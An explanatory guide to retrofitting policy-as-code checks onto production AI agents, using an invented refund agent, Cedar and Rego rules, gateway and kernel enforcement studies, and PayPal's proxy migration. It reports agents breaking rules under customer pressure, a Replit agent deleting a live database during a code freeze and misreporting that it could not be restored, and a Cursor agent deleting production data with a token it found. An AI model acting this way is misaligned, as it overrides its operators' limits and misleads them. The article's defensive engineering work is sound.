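# Adding policy-as-code to AI agents that are already in production

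## What policy-as-code is, and what changes when the agent is already running

Policy-as-code is the practice of keeping an organisation's rules as versioned, testable files that a program evaluates, instead of as prose that people have to remember. The program, called a policy engine, takes a description of a proposed action, compares it with the rules and returns a decision. Engineers first used the technique to control servers and user accounts, and now also use it to control AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act on other systems. That software, called the harness, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results.

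Many organisations put agents to work before they had any rules a machine could enforce. In an invented example, a company's customer-service agent handles 8,000 tasks a day and makes 40,000 tool calls, which are structured requests to act, each with a tool name and arguments. Most of these calls look up orders or send messages, and 2,000 are refunds. The agent issues 1,800 of the refunds without human review. The other 200 exceed 100 dollars, and a member of staff confirms each one. The agent waits for that confirmation only because of a sentence in its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task.

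### One refund, from the model to the payment system

A customer of the invented company writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for 140 dollars back. The model cannot pay anyone. All it can do is produce text, and here the text takes the form of a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-20417", "amount_cents": 14000 }
}
```

The harness reads this, finds the named tool and sends the request to the payment system, along with a credential that the company gave the agent during setup. The payment system confirms that the credential covers refunds and pays, but neither it nor the harness compares 140 with 100. The result goes back to the model, which writes to the customer.

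A policy engine can check an action at any point between the model's output and the payment. The enforcement point is where the engine's decision takes effect. It may be inside the harness or in a gateway, which is a proxy between agents and the models or tools they call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a gateway, and AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a $450 refund through it. The gateway builds a four-part request from the tool call and the login token sent with it. The principal (who is asking) comes from the token, the action is the tool name, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context contains the arguments. The refund tool runs only after the engine checks this request against a rule that permits refunds under $500 and returns "allow".

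A policy engine cannot block a call by itself. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine, is designed to return decisions and leave enforcement to the software that queries it. If the agent's harness receives "deny" and runs the call anyway, the policy is not enforced.

For agents, the useful policy decisions are allow, deny and require approval, though the names vary. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) calls them ALLOW, DENY and PROMPT. After a denial, the model receives a refusal instead of a result, and it can try something else or explain the refusal to the customer. Requiring approval takes more infrastructure because the call has to be stored until someone decides. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that stores the held call where the agent can't access it and denies the call if nobody decides in time.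 Each approval covers only the exact request, so the agent can't send 1,400 dollars after a person approves 140. The prototype released with the paper only holds calls. Resuming them safely is a feature of the company's production system, which the paper does not evaluate.

### The same threshold in a prompt and in the path

The invented company's refund rule is already in the agent's prompt. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, uses almost the same case in *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, a September 2026 interview in Help Net Security. In his example, refunds below 100 dollars go through and larger ones need a human. He argues that if the rule exists only in the prompt, it "remains an instruction". Software between the agent and the refund system can read the amount and pause the call before the refund is issued.

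A model's next call depends on the instruction, the customer's messages and whatever the tools return, whereas code that compares 14,000 cents with 10,000 gives the same result however angry the customer is. Millstone and colleagues also consider an attacker who plants text in a record that the agent will read. Because the same model reads the record and checks its own actions, the planted text can influence the safeguard too.

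Ordinary impatience from a customer may be enough to make an agent break a rule. In *Concordat* (2026), simulated customers pushed back when the agent asked them to confirm a change. The standard agent broke its rule to confirm changes first in 29 of 128 task-runs with one of Anthropic's Haiku models and in 13 of 50 tasks with OpenAI's gpt-4.1. One customer who wanted a cheaper class of flight told the agent to stop asking and just do it, and the agent made a new booking that nobody had requested.

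*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often agents broke policy on a benchmark of simulated customer service. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the calls that changed something in the airline tasks broke the policy, as did 30.8% in the retail tasks. With a check outside the model, the figures were 2.6% and 6.9%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the confirmation rule (a looser reading gives 36.8%), and the researchers were testing their own system. Their main agent ran on an open model with 26 billion parameters, far from the strongest available in October 2026. A stronger model may well follow its prompt more closely, so the direction of the result is more likely to hold for other agents than the exact percentages are.

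Rules in a prompt have some effect. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding them cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, even though the experiment withheld the facts the agents needed to apply them. An outside check can look up such facts, for example whether an order has already been refunded. But if nobody connects it to the order database, it lacks that information just as the model does.

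Checks also prevent some useful work. When Millstone and colleagues added their checks to prompted agents working on mock business systems, the share of trials with a forbidden exposure or action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share that fulfilled the task also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

### Reading a rule

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. This rule lets the invented agent issue refunds of up to 100 dollars on its own:

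```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The lines in parentheses set the scope. The requester must be this agent and the action must be this tool, but `resource` has no constraint, so it matches anything. The `when` clause adds the condition that the amount argument must be at most 10,000 cents. The amount is in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers.

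Here is the same rule in Rego, the language of OPA:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.principal == "refund-agent"
  input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
  input.args.amount_cents <= 10000
}
```

The `package` line gives the rule a name that the harness can use to query it. The `default` line sets the answer for any request that no rule covers. `allow if` starts the rule, and `input` is the structured data that the harness sends. Every line between the braces must be true for the rule to allow a request. A second `allow if` block would add an alternative set of conditions, and meeting either set would be enough.

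A 20-dollar refund passes both versions, and the 140-dollar lamp fails both. Neither version returns "require approval" yet. A Rego rule can easily do so because it can return any structured data. In AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, the documentation of a toolkit that puts OPA in front of agents' tool calls, rules return `allow`, `deny` or `requires-approval`, with a reason attached. Cedar's engine returns only Allow or Deny, so the software around it has to supply the third result. Millstone and colleagues attach it as an annotation, a label that Cedar stores but ignores. AWS's *Temporal policies* treats approval as an earlier event, so a rule can permit a sale of shares only if a matching approval came through within the past hour.

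A single character can change what a policy allows. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as "$500 or less" but implements it with `< 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars. Basu's version leaves a refund of exactly 100 dollars undecided. The invented company's staff confirm refunds *over* 100 dollars, so its policy uses `<=`. Both rules above would also allow a refund of minus 50 dollars, and whether that matters depends on how the payment system handles it.

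### Default-deny, and prohibitions that outweigh permissions

Cedar's documentation describes how the engine combines many rules into one decision. If any `forbid` rule matches, the result is Deny. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, the result is Allow. If no rule matches, the result is Deny, a behavior called default-deny.

Suppose the invented company adds a prohibition:

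```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.account_under_review };
```

A 20-dollar refund to an account under fraud review now matches one permission and one prohibition, and the engine denies it. It would still deny the refund if ten more permissions matched or the rules were in a different order. This makes `forbid` the natural way to write a hard rule, one that must not be broken whatever the agent's task, because a colleague who later adds an overly broad permission cannot accidentally override it.

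Rego doesn't deny by default or give prohibitions priority unless the policy's author writes those rules. The author sets default-deny with a `default` line and can give prohibitions priority by, for instance, allowing a request only if it has zero violations. AI SDK's toolkit allows a call that matches no rule unless the author has added a default denial, but it refuses the call if the engine crashes or can't be reached. Engineers call this failing closed, and they call it failing open when a broken check allows the call. A check that fails closed can therefore still allow calls to any tool that no rule covers.

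Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Skipping a permission is harmless because the request is then denied. But if the harness omits `account_under_review`, Cedar skips the prohibition above and allows the 20-dollar refund. Cedar's designers chose this behavior so that one faulty rule could not shut down an application with a hundred working ones. Cedar does report the error, and for refunds the surrounding software should probably deny any request that produces one.

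### From servers and user accounts to agents

TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* traces the practice to infrastructure as code, in which teams began about a decade ago to describe the servers they wanted in version-controlled files instead of configuring them by hand. OPA came into use around such systems and still checks deployments and build pipelines. Policy-as-code also draws on access control. Amazon's IAM, which governs who may use which cloud resource, also denies by default and lets prohibitions override permissions, as AWS notes on its security blog. *Cedar* (2024) introduced the Cedar language as a way to move access decisions out of application code. Agents add two difficulties. First, they choose their sequence of actions at run time, so some rules need the history of the task. Ten refunds of 90 dollars, for example, each satisfy a 100-dollar threshold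 when checked separately. AWS's temporal rules can count or add up earlier events in a session. Second, agents fill arguments with free text. An exact rule can check an amount, but not whether a message promises the customer something the company does not offer. AI SDK recommends a separate classifier for this, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that its filters for planted instructions and sensitive data now work within the policy layer.

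### What is different about a running agent

AWS says in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that teams can define rules without modifying the agent's code. Basu, in the Help Net Security interview, warns that controls become "much harder to retrofit" once agents are part of daily operations. Both can be true, because attaching the engine may be easy, but most of the work is finding out what the agent already does and who relies on it.

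Some of that behaviour is undocumented. Suppose the invented agent has come to refund late deliveries in two steps, postage first and goods later, and the warehouse now depends on this. A sensible-looking rule of one refund per order would block the second step. This would be a false block, the refusal of an action the organisation would have wanted. A tester would run into it if the agent were still in development, but this agent is already serving customers. A rule that wrongly refuses one call in a hundred would stop 400 calls a day and, if each falls in a different task, disrupt 5% of customer requests.

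Reasonable sentences do turn into such rules. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate a written policy, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could start. Refusals also change what the agent does next. *Concordat* withholds the tools that change bookings until the customer says yes. In 13 task-runs, only the unchecked agent succeeded. In 11 of these, the checked agent handed the case to a human after repeated refusals from the customer. At the invented company, those cases would go to the staff who already confirm refunds.

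A new rule also takes effect while tasks are in progress. If it requires an identity check earlier in the conversation, there is no record of one in conversations that began before recording started. With AWS's temporal rules, adding or changing a rule ends every open session that depends on temporal rules. The next request fails with an error, and the replacement session starts with an empty history, so an approval from five minutes earlier no longer counts.

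The hypothetical agent has also held a working key to the payment system since its first day. A rule at a gateway governs only the calls that pass through it, so any script or older integration that uses the same key bypasses the rule. The tools also predate the rules. A rule about what a tool returns needs a declared output format, and Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers had one.

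People also already do some of the checking. Each of the 200 daily confirmations is a manual check, in which a person reviews an agent's action before it takes effect. Reviewers look at more than the amount. One might turn down a $130 refund because the same address has reported three broken lamps since spring. This is tacit knowledge, which experienced operators act on but have never written down. A rule that encodes only the threshold sends the right refunds to the reviewers but doesn't capture how they decide whether to approve them.

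In return, the company has a record of real traffic, which no new project has. Thirty days of logs hold 1.2 million tool calls and 60,000 refunds. The team can replay a draft rule over these logs, or run it in shadow mode, which evaluates the rule on live traffic and logs its decisions without applying them. Both methods let the team count decision flips, the requests whose outcome would have changed under enforcement. Using replay, Yu and colleagues found that a rule that seemed sound as written refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful tasks. They knew which tasks had succeeded because the benchmark scored every one. The invented company has a comparable verdict only for the 6,000 refunds a month that its staff review, and none for the other 54,000.

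## Placing the check in front of agents that keep working

Before the invented company can try a rule on live traffic, it has to decide where the rule will run. That depends on which agents it has and how they reach other systems.

### Listing the agents, their keys and their routes

The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that an organisation needs an inventory of its agents: which ones exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. They also wanted a card for each agent, with evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs. For placing a check, two more columns matter: the credential behind each action and the route the action takes. The invented company's list might look like this:

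| Program | Owner | Action | Credential | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | Support engineering | Issue refunds | Shared payment key | A function in the harness calls the payment system |
| Customer-service agent | Support engineering | Look up orders | Read-only database account | Separate tool server |
| Customer-service agent | Support engineering | Send messages | Mail service token | Separate tool server |
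| Nightly script | Finance | Retry failed refunds | Shared payment key | Direct call to the payment system |
| Returns pilot agent | Nobody (the owner left) | Issue refunds | Shared payment key | A function in another harness, last active in June |

The company thought that one program issued refunds. Three do, and all three use the same payment key.

A shared key also hides who made a request. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses a company's own credentials to serve developers across the company. A developer without access to a code repository can still ask the agent for the code in it. An access rule therefore needs the identity of the person making the request, and the inventory shows where that identity is lost.

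An owner matters because somebody has to answer when a rule breaks something. Microsoft says its own IT organisation keeps ownership current by deleting agents when their owners leave the company and requiring teams to confirm periodically that their agents are still compliant and properly managed. Under that practice, the returns pilot would have been deleted when its owner left. Microsoft's account gives no figures on how well the practice works.

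*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) looks for agents on Windows computers that are missing from any inventory. A home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. Its traffic looks like any other encrypted connection, and if the model runs on the same computer, there is no outside traffic. Behaviour doesn't reliably identify agents either, because ordinary developer tools also hold connections open and run commands. In a test with 12 synthetic agents and 12 other programs, two rules that relied on behaviour alone flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. The paper's detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of these and found every agent in most of its five runs.

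The detector found an intermittently running agent in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, ten of them would still miss such an agent about 2% of the time, so a single scan isn't enough for a complete inventory. All of these results come from one workstation, and Canale and Soulis call their bench too small to rank detectors.

For agents that move money, the payment system's log is probably a better place to look. The invented company found its nightly script in that log, which showed a burst of refunds at two o'clock every morning.

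### What a rule can inspect at each point

The team could check the 140-dollar lamp refund in a gateway, at a hook in the harness, in a policy engine inside the agent's process, or in the operating system.

A gateway receives the whole request, so a rule there can compare the amount with the threshold. But it can check only the requests that the harness sends through it. In the invented company, order look-ups go to a separate tool server and could easily pass through a gateway. Refunds don't go to a tool server, because the refund tool is a function inside the harness that calls the payment system directly. To check refunds at the gateway, the team would have to move that function to a server behind it. Many harnesses can already connect to such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to agents.

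*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a large proxy of this type at the payments company PayPal. The proxy offers more than 2,000 internal tools at one address and controls which tool servers each user can reach. The paper gives the number of servers as over 100 in some places and over 200 in others. Six client programs, including Claude Code and ChatGPT, worked with the proxy without changes to the clients.

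Putting everything at one address created a problem. The descriptions of all those tools filled 70% of the model's context, the text it can take in at once, before the user had typed anything. PayPal's engineers replaced the full list with two tools, one that searches for tools and one that runs them, and the share fell to 0.8%. With this design, the calls all reach the proxy under the name of the tool that runs the others, so a rule about refunds must check the tool name inside the request.

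A harness hook is a place where the harness's developers let other code run before or after a step. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source toolkit that attaches to the hooks of several agent frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI, Google's ADK and Microsoft's own Agent Framework. The engine accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, and Microsoft says that teams don't have to rewrite their agents. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, shows the code for a loan agent. Adapted to the invented refund agent, it looks like this:

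```python
evaluator = PolicyEvaluator()
evaluator.load_policies("policies/")

agent = Agent(
    client=model_client,
    instructions=current_prompt,
    tools=[look_up_order, send_message, issue_refund],
    middleware=[
        GovernancePolicyMiddleware(evaluator=evaluator, audit_log=audit_log)
    ],
)
```

The model, prompt and tools stay unchanged. The evaluator and the `middleware` argument are new, and the harness now runs the policy check before each tool call. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents a similar connection for another framework. There, a rule can also "steer" the agent by giving it guidance instead of a flat refusal. If a refund lacks the customer's confirmation, guidance to ask for it first would be more useful than "denied".

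The second line of the code is easy to forget. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded any policies, and that a dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". A strict default-deny mode avoids this, but the team then has to permit every tool the agent already uses, which is hard to get right on the first day.

In the code above, the hook passes the call to a policy engine that runs as a library in the same process as the agent, which makes the check fast. Microsoft reports that evaluating the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, and *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds for a different local check, measured over a handful of test cases. But *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that the agent and the engine share one trust boundary, so code that can alter the agent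 can also alter the check. Microsoft itself recommends separate isolation at the container and network levels. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, teams on Microsoft's Azure cloud can also deploy the toolkit as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent.

Developers have to add a hook to each agent separately. A company with thirty agents has to make thirty releases, and someone has to check that each new agent has a hook.

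The operating system's kernel handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes, so a check there can cover actions that never pass through a tool call. But the kernel provides little information about what those actions mean. For the lamp refund, the check would receive only a process and a network address, which would be the same whether the refund was 14 dollars or 1,400. The company's refund rule therefore can't run there, although the kernel could enforce a rule that only certain programs may connect to the payment system.

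### Measuring what a check covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compares these positions by coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an action. Some are obvious, such as a request to a tool server over the network or a command that the harness starts as a separate program. Others are easier to overlook, such as a job the agent hands to a scheduler or a process that keeps running after the tool call has finished. The paper then defines eight designs, from no control to a control in the kernel, and shows which paths each design checks.

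| Position | Paths always checked, of 15 | What a rule can use | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | 1 | Full content of the request | Run a new service and redirect tool calls to it |
| Gateway that also carries local tool traffic | 3 | Full content of the request | Reroute every local tool server as well, and block direct connections |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session | Configure each harness |
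| In-process engine | 5 | Argument values | Add the engine to each agent and release it |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, addresses, process history | Install it on every machine that runs an agent |

The plain gateway may cover three more paths, depending on how a team sets it up. For example, it checks a second agent's call only if that agent also uses the gateway. Five of the 15 paths cross no enforcement point below the kernel position, so adding a gateway to harness permissions doesn't help with those five.

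These counts come from reasoning about the designs, and Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths themselves, in discussion with two AI models. They also ran an experiment in which they replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no model involved, so that every run was identical. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers checked each control's log against that record.

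The kernel position did much worse here than its 13 paths suggest. ActPlane, a research control that works inside the kernel, left eight of the 15 actions unchecked: all seven tool calls and one network transmission. A kernel control checks only operations that its developers have attached a hook to, and ActPlane had no hooks for these eight. The 13 paths are therefore the most that a control in this position could cover. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

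The 13 of 15 figure is a count of paths and the 7 of 15 figure is a count of single actions, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. All 15 actions belong to only four of the 15 paths. Nobody has yet run the other eleven paths, so the table's results for them are based only on analysis.

The design that combined harness permissions with a gateway gave almost the opposite result. It checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening direct connections. Between them, the two runs cover 14 of the 15 actions, missing only the one network transmission. The researchers didn't run both controls together, but they recommend combining a check in the harness with monitoring in the kernel.

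How much this matters depends on the agent. A coding agent writes files and starts programs all day, so a gateway alone would leave most of its work unchecked. The invented refund agent has three tools and can't run commands, so many of the 15 paths don't exist for it. It needs complete coverage only of the route to the payment system, and a rule on that route has to read the amount, which points to a gateway or a harness hook. In this experiment, "checked" means only that the action crossed the enforcement point, and a badly written rule could still have let it through.

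Before each run, the test software sent an action that the policy had to deny, and it started the run only after the control had denied the action and logged the denial. The invented company could do the same after every release by attempting a 5,000-dollar refund on a test account. This would catch the Microsoft toolkit running with no policies loaded, which a check of whether the service is up would miss.

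### How PayPal moved a running service behind a proxy

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal's engineers replaced the existing gateway between the company's applications and the AI models they used. Hundreds of applications were already in production, and the engineers ruled out any plan that required every team to update its integration.

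The team began by placing Envoy, an open-source proxy, in front of the existing service without changing anything behind it. They then moved authentication, vendor credential handling, translation between vendors' formats, spending limits and access policy into the new system one at a time. The entry point stayed the same, and the team measured the share of traffic on the new path throughout. They also moved the rules to a new engine, Open Policy Agent, after comparing its decisions with those of the old one. No integrations had to change, and the team observed no regressions during the monitored rollout. They are still retiring the old implementation piece by piece.

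A request now passes through a control service, which identifies the caller, checks whether the caller may use the model, fetches the vendor's credential and applies spending limits. These steps need information from elsewhere, so they run outside the proxy. The proxy itself handles translation, because a streamed answer can arrive in thousands of small pieces and the engineers didn't want each piece to wait for another service.

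Sasidharan and colleagues measured how much time the gateway adds. They sent up to about 2,260 requests per second to a mock model that always answered after 110 milliseconds. The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. No request failed. Conditions were favourable because all the simulated users shared one credential, which the gateway could check from memory, and the measurement excluded any work on the response. They add that the delay in production varies with the policies in use.

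*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes reporting such overhead as a share of the time the action already takes. In PayPal's benchmark, the median is about 4%. The invented agent makes five tool calls per task, so even 11 milliseconds on each would add only 55 milliseconds to a conversation. A rule that must query the order database would take longer, and a refund that waits for a person takes longer still.

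Restarts can do more damage than delay. PayPal's gateway also carries voice calls of up to 30 minutes, and a careless update would disconnect customers. Before a proxy instance shuts down, it reports itself as unhealthy, and the load balancer stops sending it new calls. Calls in progress continue, and the instance waits up to an hour for its last connection to close. Its replacement starts before it shuts down. Sasidharan and colleagues report more than ten updates during live voice traffic, with over 2,000 simultaneous calls, without a dropped call. A refund conversation is easier to protect because each tool call is short. But a refund held for approval may wait for hours, so the stored tool call has to survive a restart.

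PayPal's gateway governs which models an application may call. Tool calls go through a separate hub, and extending the gateway to them is work in progress. The migration is still a good precedent for the refund agent, but the latency figures cover only model calls. PayPal is also reporting on its own system, and it had the resources to write more than 50,000 lines of code for it. It first tried an off-the-shelf proxy, which handled basic routing but lacked the identity checks, budgets and other features PayPal needed.

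The invented company can follow the same order on a smaller scale. It moves the refund function to a tool server and places a gateway in front of the server that forwards every request unchanged. After a few days of refunds without trouble, the team adds the caller's identity to each request. It then adds the policy engine, but at first only logs the engine's decisions. If a step goes wrong, the team undoes that step and the agent keeps working.

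### When the check itself breaks

A gateway in the path of every refund is one more thing that can fail. PayPal's engineers decided in advance, for each component, what should happen to a request when that component breaks. Sasidharan and colleagues list the results:

| What fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | The gateway rejects the request |
| The engine can't evaluate an access rule | Deny |
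| The engine can't evaluate a spending rule | Deny if the rule is in force; only log if it is in shadow mode |
| A data-protection check can't finish | The gateway doesn't send the request |
| The configuration is invalid at startup | The process refuses to start |
| A new set of rules fails to load | The last good version stays in force |
| The metrics service is unavailable | Traffic continues |
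| The client disconnects halfway through an answer | The gateway still writes the usage record |

Access control and data protection fail closed, because a rule that silently stops working during an outage gives no protection. Monitoring fails open, because a broken dashboard shouldn't stop the business. Keeping the last good set of rules is a sensible compromise, but it can leave outdated rules in force. If the invented company bans refunds to accounts under fraud review and the new file doesn't load, those refunds continue. PayPal's system therefore shows administrators both the version they saved and the version the gateway is enforcing.

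Suppose the refund agent's policy engine is down for an hour and traffic is even through the day. About 83 refunds come in during that hour, eight of them above 100 dollars. If the gateway fails open, it lets all 83 through without a check, and only the sentence in the prompt can stop the agent from issuing the eight. If it fails closed, 83 customers wait. Refunds should fail closed because a late refund is annoying, but the company may never recover the money from a wrong one.

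*PolicyGuard* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data. The filter blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns unreadable output or can't be reached. The paper argues that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. This argument is weaker for a customer-service agent, because a false alarm inconveniences a customer. The staff couldn't take over during an outage either, because they normally confirm about eight refunds an hour and would have ten times as many.

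It is better to store the 83 requests and evaluate them when the engine is running again, giving each an identifier so that a repeated request isn't paid twice. The agent also needs to receive "temporarily unavailable" instead of "denied", so that it doesn't tell the customer that the company refused the refund.

The choice is harder for order look-ups. If they fail closed too, nearly every conversation stops, which halts about 330 tasks in that hour. If they fail open, one customer might see another's order. Letting look-ups through for an hour risks little if the order server itself verifies that the order belongs to the customer, but if the server relies on the gateway for that check, look-ups have to fail closed as well.

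Whatever the team chooses, it has to test the whole chain, because one component can defeat the safeguards in the others. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent software handles models' answers, attributes 44% of what it terms conflicting verdicts to fail-open handling. At one safety gate, the software turned every failure of a check into an ordinary "allow", so two later safeguards that would have failed closed received no sign of the failure. The invented company can test for this by switching off the policy engine in a test environment and requesting a refund.

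### Taking the payment key away from the agent

As long as the agent keeps its payment key, a refund can accidentally bypass the check, for instance if a developer restores an old version of the refund function. Programs the agent starts may also get the key. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found coding agents' credentials in environment variables and configuration files, which every such program inherits. A policy engine doesn't necessarily prevent this. Microsoft states that its toolkit doesn't track which keys an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends.

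PayPal gives callers a credential that works only at the gateway. The gateway identifies the caller, obtains the vendor's credential and never passes it back, so a leaked application configuration contains no vendor key. The same arrangement would suit refunds. The agent would authenticate to the gateway, and the gateway would add the payment key and send the request on only after the policy engine had approved it.

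The invented company can't simply cancel the old key, since three programs use it and two of them are not the agent it wants to control. It can make the change without interrupting refunds:

1. The team obtains a second payment key and gives it only to the gateway.
2. It points the agent's refund tool at the gateway. The old key still works, so the team can switch back within minutes.
3. It watches the payment system's log for further use of the old key. The nightly script turns up, and the team gives it its own identity at the gateway and its own rule. It shuts down the returns pilot.
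4. It waits until the old key has gone unused through a full month-end, because some jobs run only then, and cancels it.

Until the last step, the gateway's log may be incomplete. The payment system's ledger can reveal this, as the kernel sensor did for Toyoda and colleagues. If the gateway allowed 2,000 refunds in a day and the ledger contains 2,060, 60 took another route, and the team knows the size of the gap before it knows the cause. If the ledger contains fewer refunds than the gateway allowed, some allowed refunds may have failed. Microsoft notes that its own toolkit's audit trail records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

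The comparison requires a complete gateway log. PayPal's engineers first collected usage records in an in-memory queue and lost some without noticing, for instance when the queue was full or an instance shut down. They switched to the proxy's access log, which the proxy writes even when it rejects a request or the control service is down.

A network filter adds a second barrier by blocking outgoing connections that don't go through the gateway. When Toyoda and colleagues added one to a plain gateway, it stopped both of the direct network actions in their workload, and the kernel sensor confirmed that neither had taken effect. For the invented company, the filter would also block direct connections that use a forgotten copy of the old key on the agent's machines before the key expires. The team should run the filter in logging mode first, because a running agent may depend on connections that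 nobody documented.

All of this makes a compromise of the gateway more damaging. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is a high-value target because it has access to every provider, and that it needs protection as strict as that of the most sensitive system it serves. The invented company can limit the damage by asking the payment provider for a key that can only issue refunds.

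## Choosing the first rules that must never be broken

Every refund at the invented company now passes through a gateway with a policy engine behind it, but the engine has no rules yet. The team should start with four or five hard rules rather than the whole customer-service handbook, because somebody has to connect each rule to the facts it needs, test it against the agent's ordinary work, and answer for it when it blocks a customer's refund.

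The team collects candidates from four sources: published incidents, legal and contractual duties, a hazard analysis of the agent's tools, and the limits that already apply to human staff. It writes each candidate as one sentence, "never do X unless Y", and asks four questions about it:

1. Is the harm severe or impossible to undo?
2. Can a program recognise a breach from the tool call and from facts it can look up?
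3. Is the forbidden action rare in legitimate work?
4. Does somebody have the authority to own the rule, which includes deciding on exceptions?

A candidate goes on the first list only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The team shouldn't add up points instead, because high severity can't make up for a harm the engine can't detect. Severity should be judged by the worst call the tool accepts. A typical wrong refund might cost 40 dollars, but the tool's amount argument would also accept 40,000. The third question limits the damage from a badly written rule, because a rule can't block much legitimate work where there is little of it.

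### Three incidents and the rules that were missing

In each of these cases, the system that carried out the harmful action accepted the credentials behind it.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change production systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

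A rule that would have stopped it is "never change or delete data in a production database unless a person has approved that command". To apply this rule, the engine must determine whether the database is in production, whether an approval exists and whether the command changes or deletes data. A label and a stored record can easily supply the first two facts. The third is harder to establish because a command may start a script whose deletions don't appear in the command's text. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, a remedy that depends less on reading commands.

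The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware (2026), the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single call. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and found a Railway access token on the user's machine. Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, although its dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay to the API.

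The missing rule here is "never delete a production volume unless a person has approved deleting that volume". The request contains the operation's name, `volumeDelete`, but the volume's identifier doesn't show whether it belongs to production, so the engine has to look that up. The rule also has to run somewhere that receives the request. The agent used a command-line program to send its request straight to Railway, so a gateway in front of the agent's tools would never have received it. Railway could have applied the rule, but its interface treated the request like any other from a deployment script.

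A narrower token would have helped only if it couldn't delete the database volume. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, wrote that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Railway's project tokens limit a program to one project or environment. If the domains and the database belong to the same project, the token also needs a limit on which operations it can perform.

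The third case involved an AI-assisted tool from Meta that helps people locked out of Instagram. Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April 2026 and that Meta discovered on 31 May. The tool didn't verify that an email address belonged to the account, so attackers could obtain links to reset other people's passwords (Security Boulevard, *Meta AI Support Data Breach Affects Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, 2026). Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks Meta's assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's account, and the assistant sends a one-time code to the new address. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication.

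For this tool, the rule is "never send a reset code to an address that was not on the account before the conversation began". The engine needs the account's contact details and the time each was added. A rule that checked only whether the address was on the account would have allowed the attack in the video, because the assistant had just added the address.

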